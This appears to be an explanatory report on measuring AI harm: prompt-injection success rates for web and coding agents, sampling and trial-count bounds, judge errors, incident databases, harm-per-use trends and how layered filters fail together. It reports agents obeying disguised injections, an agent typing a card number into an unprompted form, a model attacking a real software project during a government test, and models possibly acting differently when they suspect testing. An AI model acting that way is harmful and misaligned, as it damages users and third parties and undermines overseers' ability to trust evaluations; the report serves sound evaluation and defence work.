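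Seip and colleagues break down their results by website and by the wording of the user's request, but not by effort, so their test design is more useful so far than their numbers. The totals do suggest that ability was not the main limit on how often the agents obeyed injections. An undefended agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna completed 97.6% of the users' tasks in the modified WASP but obeyed only 3 of 42 injections (7.1%). In a second set of 65 tests, the injection was disguised as a necessary step in the user's own task, such as shutting down a service before installing a program. The same agent obeyed 38.5% of these. An agent based on the smaller Qwen3.8-27B obeyed 4.8% in the first set and 46.2% in the second, counting a task as a failure if any of three runs went wrong. The two sets also use different websites and harmful actions, so the disguise may not explain the whole gap.

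Reading the records of failed attacks also helps. INFUSE distinguishes agents that recognised an injection from agents that lacked a tool or hit a software error. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build, which each carried out between 38 and 40 of 44 attacks. The study linked one agent's slightly lower attack success rate to errors that also spoiled legitimate tasks, and found no sign that this agent was better at rejecting malicious requests. The difference was only two attacks, so ranking the agents by it would be unwise.

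Sometimes another part of the system stops the attack. *Prismata* (2026), a defence for web agents, neutralised 93.1% of attacks on average, and only 0.7% succeeded. The agent apparently ignored most of the remaining attacks, so the same defence might do worse with a more obedient model.

A model that is safe only because it lacks ability can become unsafe when it is upgraded. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control physical machines. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72% of cases when the model did little reasoning before it acted and in 94% when it did a lot. It never refused. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 36 cases per setting, but the rise is too large to put down to chance. But more capable models are not always more dangerous. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol was far harder to attack than the much older GPT-4o.

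### How many trials are enough

A model can also look safe because testers tried each request too few times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request nine hundred times and answer it harmfully the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words with its usual randomness and the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

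The ranking changed too. Qwen2.5 7B also began at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, while Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 1.0% to 27.1%. Two models that look almost equally safe after one answer can therefore differ widely after 10,000.

The 74.0% is easy to misread because it includes requests that got only one harmful answer in 10,000, which a person who asks once would almost never see. The result also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it would mark about 63% of requests as harmful even for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

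Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, and Angell and colleagues offer a method called *importance sampling* that needs fewer answers. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then sample from that version and weight the harmful answers to correct for the change. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model would write answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the unsafe version would, each harmful answer counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). A harmful answer that is 200 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as 1/200 of an answer. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of answers sampled, estimates how often the original model would answer harmfully. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the answers. The method requires access to the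 model's internals, so outside testers usually can't use it on closed models.

A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because *e*^−3 is about 0.05. With 300 failure-free trials the bound is 1%, and a bound of one in a million requires 3 million failure-free trials. A model with a failure rate of one in a million would still give about one harmful answer a day if it received a million queries a day.

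Small tests give very high upper bounds on the failure rate. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their hardest attacks on two Claude models. None worked on Claude Opus 5, and two worked on Claude Sonnet 5. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 30% for Opus 5 (the exact formula gives 26%), so ten attacks are not enough to show that Opus 5 is more robust than Sonnet 5.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases that matter. Running ten attacks a hundred times each gives 1,000 trials but very little information about an eleventh attack.

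Retries raise the success rate in these tests too. The best attacks in Hofer and colleagues' study succeeded against GPT-5 about 5% of the time, or 30% when any success within four attempts counted. Four attempts at 5% each could succeed on at most 20% of tasks, so the two figures must come from somewhat different trials.

### From a low rate to a claim of safety

A developer can infer from a low rate of misbehaviour in tests that a model is safe only if the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use, the judge labels the results correctly, and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

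A fixed set of test attacks goes out of date. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that WASP's original attacks no longer work against recent models. The researchers strengthened the attacks, which then succeeded against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4 in about 17% of cases. They describe this rate as a lower bound because someone could write better attacks.

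Real attackers also learn from failure. ANGLER, the attack program in Huang and colleagues' paper of the same name, revises its attacks according to which ones nearly worked. It succeeded in 20.4% of trials, compared with 15.2% for attacks chosen at random. The gain against a single model is less certain. Three runs of ANGLER against Qwen3-VL had success rates of 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%, compared with 11.6% for random attacks. *MUZZLE* (2026) reports a much bigger difference for another program that adapts its attacks, with a success rate of 86.7%, compared with 20% for WASP's fixed templates. However, the comparison used goals that the program had already achieved, which favours it.

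Good results on one kind of input may not carry over to another. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed 3% of malicious requests from users but 36% of injections in web pages, while agents based on Qwen3-VL-30B obeyed 58% of the requests and 28% of the injections. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never clicked on Huang and colleagues' pop-ups, but when the attacker's text appeared in the user's own request, at least 32% of attacks on each model succeeded. The attacker's goal also matters, since an agent that never sends money to a stranger might still change one important fact in a summary. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that testers often try many wordings for the same few goals.

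Tests can also overestimate the risk. Most of the prompt injections that Google found on the web were crude, so expert attacks in a test may succeed much more often than the attacks an agent usually encounters.

Judges also make mistakes. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether agents had obeyed malicious requests, and it agreed with two human reviewers on 99.55% of 672 results, disagreeing on about three. That is very good for a test in which more than a quarter of the attacks succeed. But if a model misbehaves in only one trial in a thousand, most of the failures such a judge reported would be false alarms, as with the classifier that counts rare harmful prompts.

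A judge may also rely too much on what the agent writes about its own work. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) compared 9,449 pairs of runs, in which an agent did the same task with and without an attack. In 29.1% of the pairs, the judge rated the normal run good and the attacked run bad. In about one in seven of those, the agent took the same actions in both runs and only its final message differed. AgentDojo and Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by having a program check the state of the simulated service. Such a program is reliable, but it checks only for the harm its author expected.

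The last assumption, that a model behaves the same when it suspects a test, is the hardest to check. Seip and colleagues noticed that models correctly inferred that sites were fake when their web addresses contained "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself. They replaced these addresses with realistic ones such as reddit.com. They also removed the words "ATTENTION ATTENTION" from the start of the injections, because well-trained models used them to recognise an attack.

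It isn't obvious how a model's suspicion that it is being tested would change the results. The model might behave better because it expects to be watched, or take risks because it believes nothing is real. More trials in the same artificial setting would not help, since they would all have the same flaw. The 3/*n* bound then applies only to the model's behaviour in that setting, not in real use.

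### Harmful behaviour without an attack

Some agents misbehave even when nobody attacks them. Wu and colleagues included clean web pages in their tests, which offered a chance to do something unsafe but contained no injected or deceptive text. One page has a form for choosing university courses with a field for a credit card number, which an agent may fill in because it mistakes the field for part of the task. In the injection tests, the SeeAct harness took the unsafe action on 50.0% of the clean pages and 49.4% of the pages with an injection. Without the clean pages, a tester would have reported an attack success rate of 49% and blamed the injections, which made no measurable difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that obvious attack phrases sometimes even make the model more cautious.

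In July 2026, a model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that evaluates advanced AI). No attacker's input caused this, and the institute says that no harm resulted. Exposure and harm metrics would therefore both miss the case, as would a database of incidents that lists only cases with victims. An attack success rate would not apply, because there was no attacker whose goal the model could meet. A behaviour metric would include the case if the testers were looking for harmful actions in general, not just those on a list of expected ones. But unless they also recorded how severe each action was, the attack would count as one harmful action, the same as an agent upvoting the wrong post, even though it was far more serious.

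## Counting harm in the world

Hidden instructions and bad answers matter because they can cause lost money, injury or death. If evaluators could count that damage completely and quickly, they would have much less need for the other metrics.

In practice, harm counts are incomplete, late and partly a matter of luck. In the hypothetical email case, the assistant ordered five fraudulent payments and two customers lost money. If each order has a 40% chance of causing a loss, five orders would produce no victims in about one year in thirteen, even though the assistant would be just as dangerous in that year as in any other.

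### What gets into an incident database

Much of the public record of AI harm is in databases of news reports. Mengesha and colleagues used two of the best known, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Contributors submit articles to the AIID, and human editors check them. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories. By mid-2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

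The OECD's sixfold higher count may partly reflect duplicates. Its software may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events, so one death can become several incidents when a lawsuit follows months later. The AIID depends heavily on a few people, since 123 named contributors made 84% of its submissions.

A harm reaches either database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved, makes a record and reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each of these six steps, the database would hold one in 64. Some harms are also more likely to be missed than others. The databases will probably include a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in English but miss a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking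 country, because no single victim can afford to pursue the case and no journalist writes about it.

The mix of incidents in a database is a poor guide to the mix of harms in the world. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from a tracker run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It puts 567 of them under malicious actors and only 42 under human-computer interaction. Malicious actors may cause far more incidents, but a deepfake scam is also easier to recognise as an AI incident than a slowly growing dependence on a chatbot. The severity ratings it uses cover ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to damage to democracy, but not psychological harm.

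Counting incidents one at a time also hides harm that accumulates across them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of Grok, a chatbot that produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at its peak. Each image alone might score 2 or 3 for severity, but millions of them together reach 4 or 5, and a database might record them all as a single entry.

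### Harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues first specify what to count so that they can separate harm from usage volume. Their questions have four parts, abbreviated SORT: a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count, and a timeframe. For driverless cars, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage happen per million miles on American public roads in a calendar year.

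The analyst then looks for the best available evidence on each quantity, starting with direct measurements such as official crash reports. If there are none, the analyst combines partial sources, and if that isn't possible, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains. The final result gets the lower of the two estimates' confidence levels.

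If *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the amounts of harm in two periods, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ the usage volumes, the trend in harm per use is

ln(*H*₂/*H*₁) − ln(*V*₂/*V*₁).

A negative result means that harm grew more slowly than use, or fell faster. This trend and the trend in usage volume together give four trajectories:

| | Usage volume rises | Usage volume falls |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rises | Escalating | Concentrating |
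| Harm per use falls | Mitigating | Receding |

"Concentrating" means that fewer people use the system but its users fare worse. None of the labels describes the size of the problem. Harm can grow every year on a "mitigating" trajectory and can still be large on a "receding" one.

A question is *unclassifiable* if the evidence cannot establish both trends or reliably tell them apart. The method also applies this label if a trend changes by less than about 5%, which it counts as flat. This is a weakness, because a harm rate that good data show to be steady gets the same label as one that nobody can estimate.

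Abstaining can prevent bad mistakes, though. In one source on data breaches at financial firms, the number at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, a 57% drop that could be mistaken for a real improvement. But breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and the fall at large firms may mostly reflect noise and changes in who contributed data, as Mengesha and colleagues think. Because nobody knows how many attacks the firms faced, Mengesha and colleagues also call the question unclassifiable. They do the same for wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors. Campaigners documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, but there is no national count of police searches to divide by.

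### Chatbots and self-harm

In their main case, bad answers to Americans in crisis rose 1.7-fold while the number of these conversations tripled. The formula gives 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59, a fall of about 44% in bad answers per conversation, so the case is classed as "mitigating".

To test how firm this is, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each conversation estimate by a factor of 1.5. They treated these as 95% ranges and drew many random combinations, which gave 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. Their formulas and inputs imply a chance of about 82% that bad answers per conversation fell by more than the 5% margin, and about 14% that they rose by more than it. The method subtracts the second chance from the first and moves the remaining 31% or so to "unclassifiable", as a penalty for uncertainty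 about the direction. The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that chatbots improved.

The calculation also wrongly treats errors in the two estimates as independent. The harm estimate is the number of conversations multiplied by a failure rate from OpenAI's tests, which was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Dividing harm by conversations therefore leaves only the failure rate. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is mostly a restatement of one company's test scores, not separate evidence from the world.

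Yearly totals also don't show how harm changes within a year. On the paper's estimates, the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose about sevenfold, from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, but the assumed failure rate fell by a slightly larger factor. December 2025 would therefore have had slightly fewer bad answers than January 2024, even though the total for 2025 was much higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

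The incident databases provide little independent check. In the AIID, a language model found two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025, and counted two harms in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. Almost all of the increase in harms came from two entries. One was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so the count of harms included an exposure figure. The OECD's monitor produced 85 matches over the two years, but only four separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

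Three kinds of figures are now available for roughly the same problem:

| Metric | Figure | If the model improved and the number of users in crisis stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | No change |
| Behaviour | ChatGPT's score on a self-harm test rose from 0.846 to 0.934 between two recent models | Improves at once |
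| Harm | The AIID has two individual cases from 2024 and six from 2025, across all chatbots | Could rise or fall for years |

The exposure rate dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) updates the number of users but not the rate. If the rate is still 0.15%, ChatGPT's billion weekly users would include about 1.5 million people in crisis, up from 1.3 million in December 2025.

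The behaviour scores come from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3 Instant and of GPT-5.6 Sol, as updated in August 2026. An outside assessment, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, was less favourable. It used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where it should have. The institute also found that parents often received no alert.

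OpenAI objected that most of the tests may have ended before the parental controls took effect, according to a Reuters story reported in Chinese by 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). That might explain some of the missing alerts, though the testers replied that they had linked some accounts long enough for the controls to work. A delay does not explain the missed referrals, because those depend on what the chatbot wrote. Some disagreement about the answers is unavoidable, since the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed only 71–77% of the time.

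The harm count would be the slowest to respond to a better model and the hardest to interpret. If the AIID recorded three cases next year instead of six, that could easily be luck, because even if the average stayed at six a year, about 15% of years would have three or fewer. The count could also rise after the model improved, as families and lawyers uncovered older cases. A court in California has joined several mental-health lawsuits about ChatGPT into one proceeding, and OpenAI expects more. Many of the conversations in these lawsuits were with models that the company has since replaced.

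The causes of harm are also disputed. Roughly nine people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them will have talked to it about their plans, so a death after such a conversation doesn't show that the chatbot contributed. Incident reports also leave out conversations that persuaded someone to call a friend.

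### Injury crashes per mile

Harm from driverless cars is much easier to count. A crash happens at a known time and place, operators are legally required to report it, and the cars log every mile. The American regulator received 537 reports of incidents within the scope of Mengesha and colleagues' question in 2024, and 1,021 in 2025. Miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles. However, the 2025 mileage is an extrapolation. The regulator also changed its reporting rules in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), and the calculation does not adjust for this.

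Injury crashes are a better measure than all crashes, because they depend less on who bothers to report a dent. Waymo, the largest American operator, publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, through June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
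| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 1,020. About 3 of those crashes caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 that severe. Three is a small number, but luck is not a plausible explanation for a gap that wide.

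Each step in building the human benchmark is open to argument. Waymo started from police records in the counties where it operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and each human driver in it has had a crash. Dividing the number of human crashes by the miles of all human drivers would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

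The human benchmark also varies more between cities than Waymo's own injury rate does. Waymo reports a 90% reduction relative to human drivers in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Its cars have a somewhat higher injury rate in Los Angeles (0.86 against 0.67), but most of the difference arises because the human rate is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles.

Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare (Quartz, 2026). Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, so the comparison can't show whether deaths alone fell as much. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data for such a benchmark. The comparison also adjusts for location but not for time of day, although human drivers crash more often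 late at night. Accounting for these problems could shrink the 82% reduction, but only very large errors could eliminate it.

Waymo avoids disputes about cause by counting every injury crash in which its car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. Understanding AI, a newsletter, looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel that came off. Counting only crashes that were clearly Waymo's fault would make the cars look far safer, but someone would have to judge fault in each case, which a comparison group makes unnecessary.

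A similar study of chatbots would compare suicides among users with suicides among comparable non-users. This would be much harder, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. But it would capture lives saved, which incident databases can't.

### When few people seem to have been hurt

Defenders of an AI system sometimes argue that it is safe because millions of people have used it and few have come to harm. This argument has some merit, since hospitals would have noticed long ago if one conversation in a thousand led to an immediate injury. But it can support a claim of safety only if people notice the harm and trace it to the system, they keep using the system in much the same way, and attackers don't try harder.

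People almost certainly notice Waymo's injury crashes, but fraud victims often tell nobody. According to surveys cited by Mengesha and colleagues, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud in the United States complain to a government agency or a consumer body. If one harm in twenty leads to a report, a year without any reports is compatible with about 60 harms, by the rule of three. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calls the first stage of an AI harm "no evidenced occurrence" and warns against reading it as proof that no harm exists.

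People can also notice a harm without connecting it to AI. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious but thought her job search was the cause. Unless someone reads the conversations, a death like hers will not be counted as an AI incident, even if the chatbot made things worse. Likewise, a man wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition search may never learn that software identified him.

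A good record may also come from a system that has since been replaced. On one of OpenAI's mental-health tests, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.944 and its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 0.883. If the score is read as the share of good answers, the failure rate roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. Deaths take months or years to appear in court cases and databases, so a low count at the time of the switch would have reflected older models. Users and their surroundings change too. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so its 271 million miles provide very little evidence about driving in snow.

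Attackers are the biggest problem for the argument because, unlike road conditions, they respond to what they can gain. Fraudsters will write better invoices once enough assistants can pay bills. Until early 2024, security researchers had reported little concrete evidence of attackers using generative AI, so the low count of harm in those years partly reflected how little attackers had tried. In November 2025, as Mengesha and colleagues recount, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack large companies and government agencies with very little human involvement.

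## How exposure and outcome relate in robust and fragile models

The steps from attempt to loss in the email example fit into one formula, which applies to harmful inputs that reach a trained model. Poisoned training data need separate treatment because a model learns from many examples at once.

### The formula

Suppose attackers make *N* attempts in a year. If *r* is the reach rate, *N* × *r* harmful inputs reach the model, and if *s* is the model's susceptibility, the result is *N* × *r* × *s* harmful answers or actions. If *e* is the chance that the behaviour takes effect and *v* is the average damage when it does, then

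expected harm = *N* × *r* × *s* × *e* × *v*.

In the email example this is 1,000 × 10% × 5% × 40% × €4,000 = €8,000, the amount the two customers lost.

The formula is exact as long as each factor describes what is left after the previous step, so *s* has to be the model's susceptibility to the inputs that got past the filter. Testers often measure its susceptibility to everything the fraudsters sent and use that as *s*, but the two may differ.

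An exposure metric measures only *N* × *r*. A test that sends attacks straight to the model measures *s*, and an attack success rate for the whole system measures *r* × *s*, or *r* × *s* × *e* if success means the money has gone. A harm metric measures the whole product but doesn't show which factor is responsible. Because the factors multiply, halving any of them halves the expected harm, and if any factor is zero, the expected harm is zero, as with an assistant that cannot make payments.

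The product excludes harm that occurs without a harmful input, such as when an agent types a credit card number into a harmless form. This harm has to be counted separately and added.

### Two systems

Suppose two systems each face 10,000 attempts. System A has a fragile model behind a strict filter, and system B has a robust model and no filter. The last two rows show what happens if A's filter weakens or someone discovers a new attack that works on B.

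| | Reach rate | Harmful inputs that reach the model | Susceptibility | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3% | 300 | 70% | 210 |
| System B | 100% | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| A with a weaker filter | 30% | 3,000 | 70% | 2,100 |
| B after a new attack | 100% | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |

At the start, B has 33 times A's exposure but produces less than a quarter as many harmful outputs. A's filter would have to block 99.3% of attempts, instead of 97%, for A to produce as few harmful outputs as B.

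A's filter might weaken if attackers switch to a language it handles poorly. An accurate exposure count would show the tenfold rise, but a count based on the filter's own log might miss it, and a test of A's model alone would still give 70%. The new attack on B, by contrast, raises harmful outputs fortyfold while exposure stays at 10,000. A test of the whole system would catch both changes if it included the new language and the new attack.

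Exposure can still be a good guide to changes in outcomes within one system. As long as system A keeps the same model and faces the same kinds of attack, it produces about seven harmful outputs for every ten harmful inputs that reach it. Exposure is a poor way to compare systems, because models differ so much in susceptibility. In Khodayari's trials, small open models followed injections about seven times as often as closed ones.

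The table also gives every harmful output equal weight. If A's were insults and B's were payments to fraudsters, B's 50 would probably do more damage than A's 210.

### A fragile model behind a real filter

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a system much like A. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is small and answers most harmful requests. Their filter, Jev, returns a probability for any judgement a developer specifies. They used it to judge whether each prompt was harmful, and blocked every prompt that scored 50% or more. The harmful prompts came from two public test sets, AdvBench and XSTest. XSTest also supplied 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous.

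| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts labelled harmful | 720 | 720 |
| Reached the model | 720 | 22 |
| Answered by the model | 527 | 17 |
| Answered, as a share of those that reached it | 73% | 77% |
| Safe prompts that got no answer | 3 of 250 (1.2%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |

The model remained as fragile as before, but exposure and answers both fell by 97%, so in this test the drop in exposure predicted the drop in answers almost perfectly.

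A prompt counted as "answered" if the reply reached the user and contained none of 14 typical refusal phrases, which is a loose standard. One of the researchers read 40 of the 527 unfiltered answers and found 34 harmful and six safe. At that rate, about 450 of the 527 would be harmful, though a sample of 40 is consistent with anything from about 370 to 490. The sample included none of the 17 answers that remained with the filter on, and the harmful proportion of those could be different.

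The filter also blocked harmless questions, including "What is suicide?". Ordinary users would probably run into this less often, because XSTest's safe prompts are designed to confuse filters. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a more lenient filter with a second check on doubtful answers. This cut refusals of safe prompts to 4.0%, but let 59 harmful prompts reach the model, which answered 40 of them. Raising the original filter's threshold until it refused the same 4.0% of safe prompts worked slightly better, with the model answering 4.6% of harmful prompts instead of 5.6%. When they tuned all the thresholds together, the second check gave a small advantage, but it was unclear whether this extended to prompts they had not used for tuning.

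The same filter had a reach rate of 0.6% on AdvBench, where 3 of 520 prompts got through, and 9.5% on XSTest, where 19 of 200 did. A reach rate therefore depends on both the filter and the set of attempts, and a vendor who quotes one without describing the attempts leaves out information that could change the rate by a factor of sixteen.

### Why separate measurements may not multiply

A developer who puts B's model behind A's filter can multiply their failure rates to estimate the number of harmful outputs only if the two fail independently. In that case, with a filter that misses 3% of attacks and a model that obeys 0.5% of attacks, the developer would expect 1.5 harmful outputs from 10,000 attempts.

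#### Inputs that pass the filter are not a random sample

Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 attempts are crude and 1,000 are subtle. The filter misses 1% of the crude ones and 21% of the subtle ones, so 90 crude and 210 subtle inputs reach the model, which is 300 in total, or 3% of attempts. The model obeys 1% of crude inputs and 40% of subtle ones. In a test without the filter it would obey 490, a susceptibility of 4.9%. Multiplying the 300 inputs that get through by 4.9% gives about 15 harmful outputs, but the real number is about 85, because most of those inputs are subtle. The model's susceptibility to the inputs that reach it is 28%. An engineer who looked only at those inputs could easily conclude that the model had become more fragile after the company installed the filter.

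The Jev test shows the same kind of selection. XSTest supplied 28% of the harmful prompts but 19 of the 22 that reached the model. Without a filter, the model had answered 89% of XSTest's harmful prompts and 67% of AdvBench's, so from the change in the mix alone we would expect it to answer about 19 of the 22. It answered 17, close to the 16 that simple multiplication predicts, but the closeness may be luck because there were so few prompts.

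Multiplying the two rates could not have caused a large error in that case, because a model cannot answer more prompts than reach it. In general, the share of attempts that succeed cannot exceed either the reach rate or the susceptibility to unfiltered attacks, so the product is too low by at most a factor of one divided by the larger of the two. That limit is 1.4 for system A and 33 for B's model behind A's filter, which could therefore produce as many as 50 harmful outputs instead of the predicted 1.5. Developers can multiply fairly safely when the model is fragile, but they need to test the assembled system when it is robust.

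#### Filters and models can share weaknesses

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same input. If they fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, then both fail with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the product of the two rates, and the second can be much larger when failures are rare. With a 3% reach rate, a 5% susceptibility to unfiltered attacks and a correlation of 0.4 between them, the product is 0.15% but the true rate is about 1.6%, about eleven times as high.

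A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for similar layers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks on an agent's actions fail together, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors were independent, they would have missed 1.1% in common, but they missed 5.2% in common, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A layer of fixed rules that looks for patterns in the text missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges missed 1.3% in common, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. The rules plausibly make different mistakes because they don't use a language model.

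Detectors may also fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Yang found that difficulty could explain 32% to 62% of the link between judges, depending on how one measures it. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards and could not show that failures overlapped more between any two of them than between two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. The cause makes no difference to a company estimating how many attacks will succeed, but it matters to one choosing another layer, because a very different kind of detector will help less if the remaining inputs are hard for every detector.

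Language is probably a weakness that safety filters share. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in Latin letters, which an input filter and an output filter may both fail to understand. Multiplying their miss rates from English tests would therefore understate the risk in India. It also warns that a judge from the same model family as the model it supervises may be fooled by the same input. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that each model answered hundreds of persuasively worded harmful requests that two kinds of guard also failed to block.

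Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared predictions built from separate measurements with tests of the assembled safeguards. Wherever the data were good enough to compare, the predictions were too low. The predicted refusal rate for harmless prompts was also too low, at 60% compared with a measured 83%.

#### The rates change in use

A filter can get worse without any attacker. Many assistants look up documents and add them to the user's question before passing it to the model. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful questions and tested five models as input filters on the combined text. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, mostly from right to wrong, and the share of harmful questions that the filters missed rose by about 7 percentage points. A company that tested its filter on questions alone would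 underestimate the reach rate of a product that adds documents.

Attackers make the rates even less stable, because they switch to whatever gets past the filter. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards, a model trained to spot harmful text, let through 3% of requests under one kind of attack and 19% under another that took a thirtieth of the effort. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on the testers' method, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling as well as the model, so the rate can change even when the model doesn't. There may also be a limit to what better filters can achieve. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some models no efficient filter can distinguish every harmful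 prompt from harmless ones.

#### Repeated tries add up

At a susceptibility of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is 63%. The chance is 39% for system B, at 0.5% per try, and 88% for system A, where a try has to get past the filter and then the model.

Real tries are not independent, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-copies of one prompt, fresh variations and attacks adjusted after each failure would all give different overall chances of success. If the 1% means that one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, repeating a randomly chosen request 100 times still succeeds only 1% of the time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models cases in between by drawing each request's chance of success from a beta distribution. With an average of 1% and a wide spread (parameters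 0.1 and 9.9), 100 tries at one request succeed at least once about 22% of the time.

The same work considers *N* prompts, of which a share *h* is harmful. If each harmful prompt is an independent draw with an average success rate *θ*, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *hθ*)^*N*. In a million prompts of which 0.1% are harmful, a model as robust as B would give about five harmful answers and have a less than 1% chance of giving none.

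### When exposure can stand in for harm

Medical researchers often measure something quick in place of the outcome they care about, such as whether a tumour shrinks instead of how long the patient lives. They call the quick measure a *surrogate endpoint* and have learned to use it carefully.

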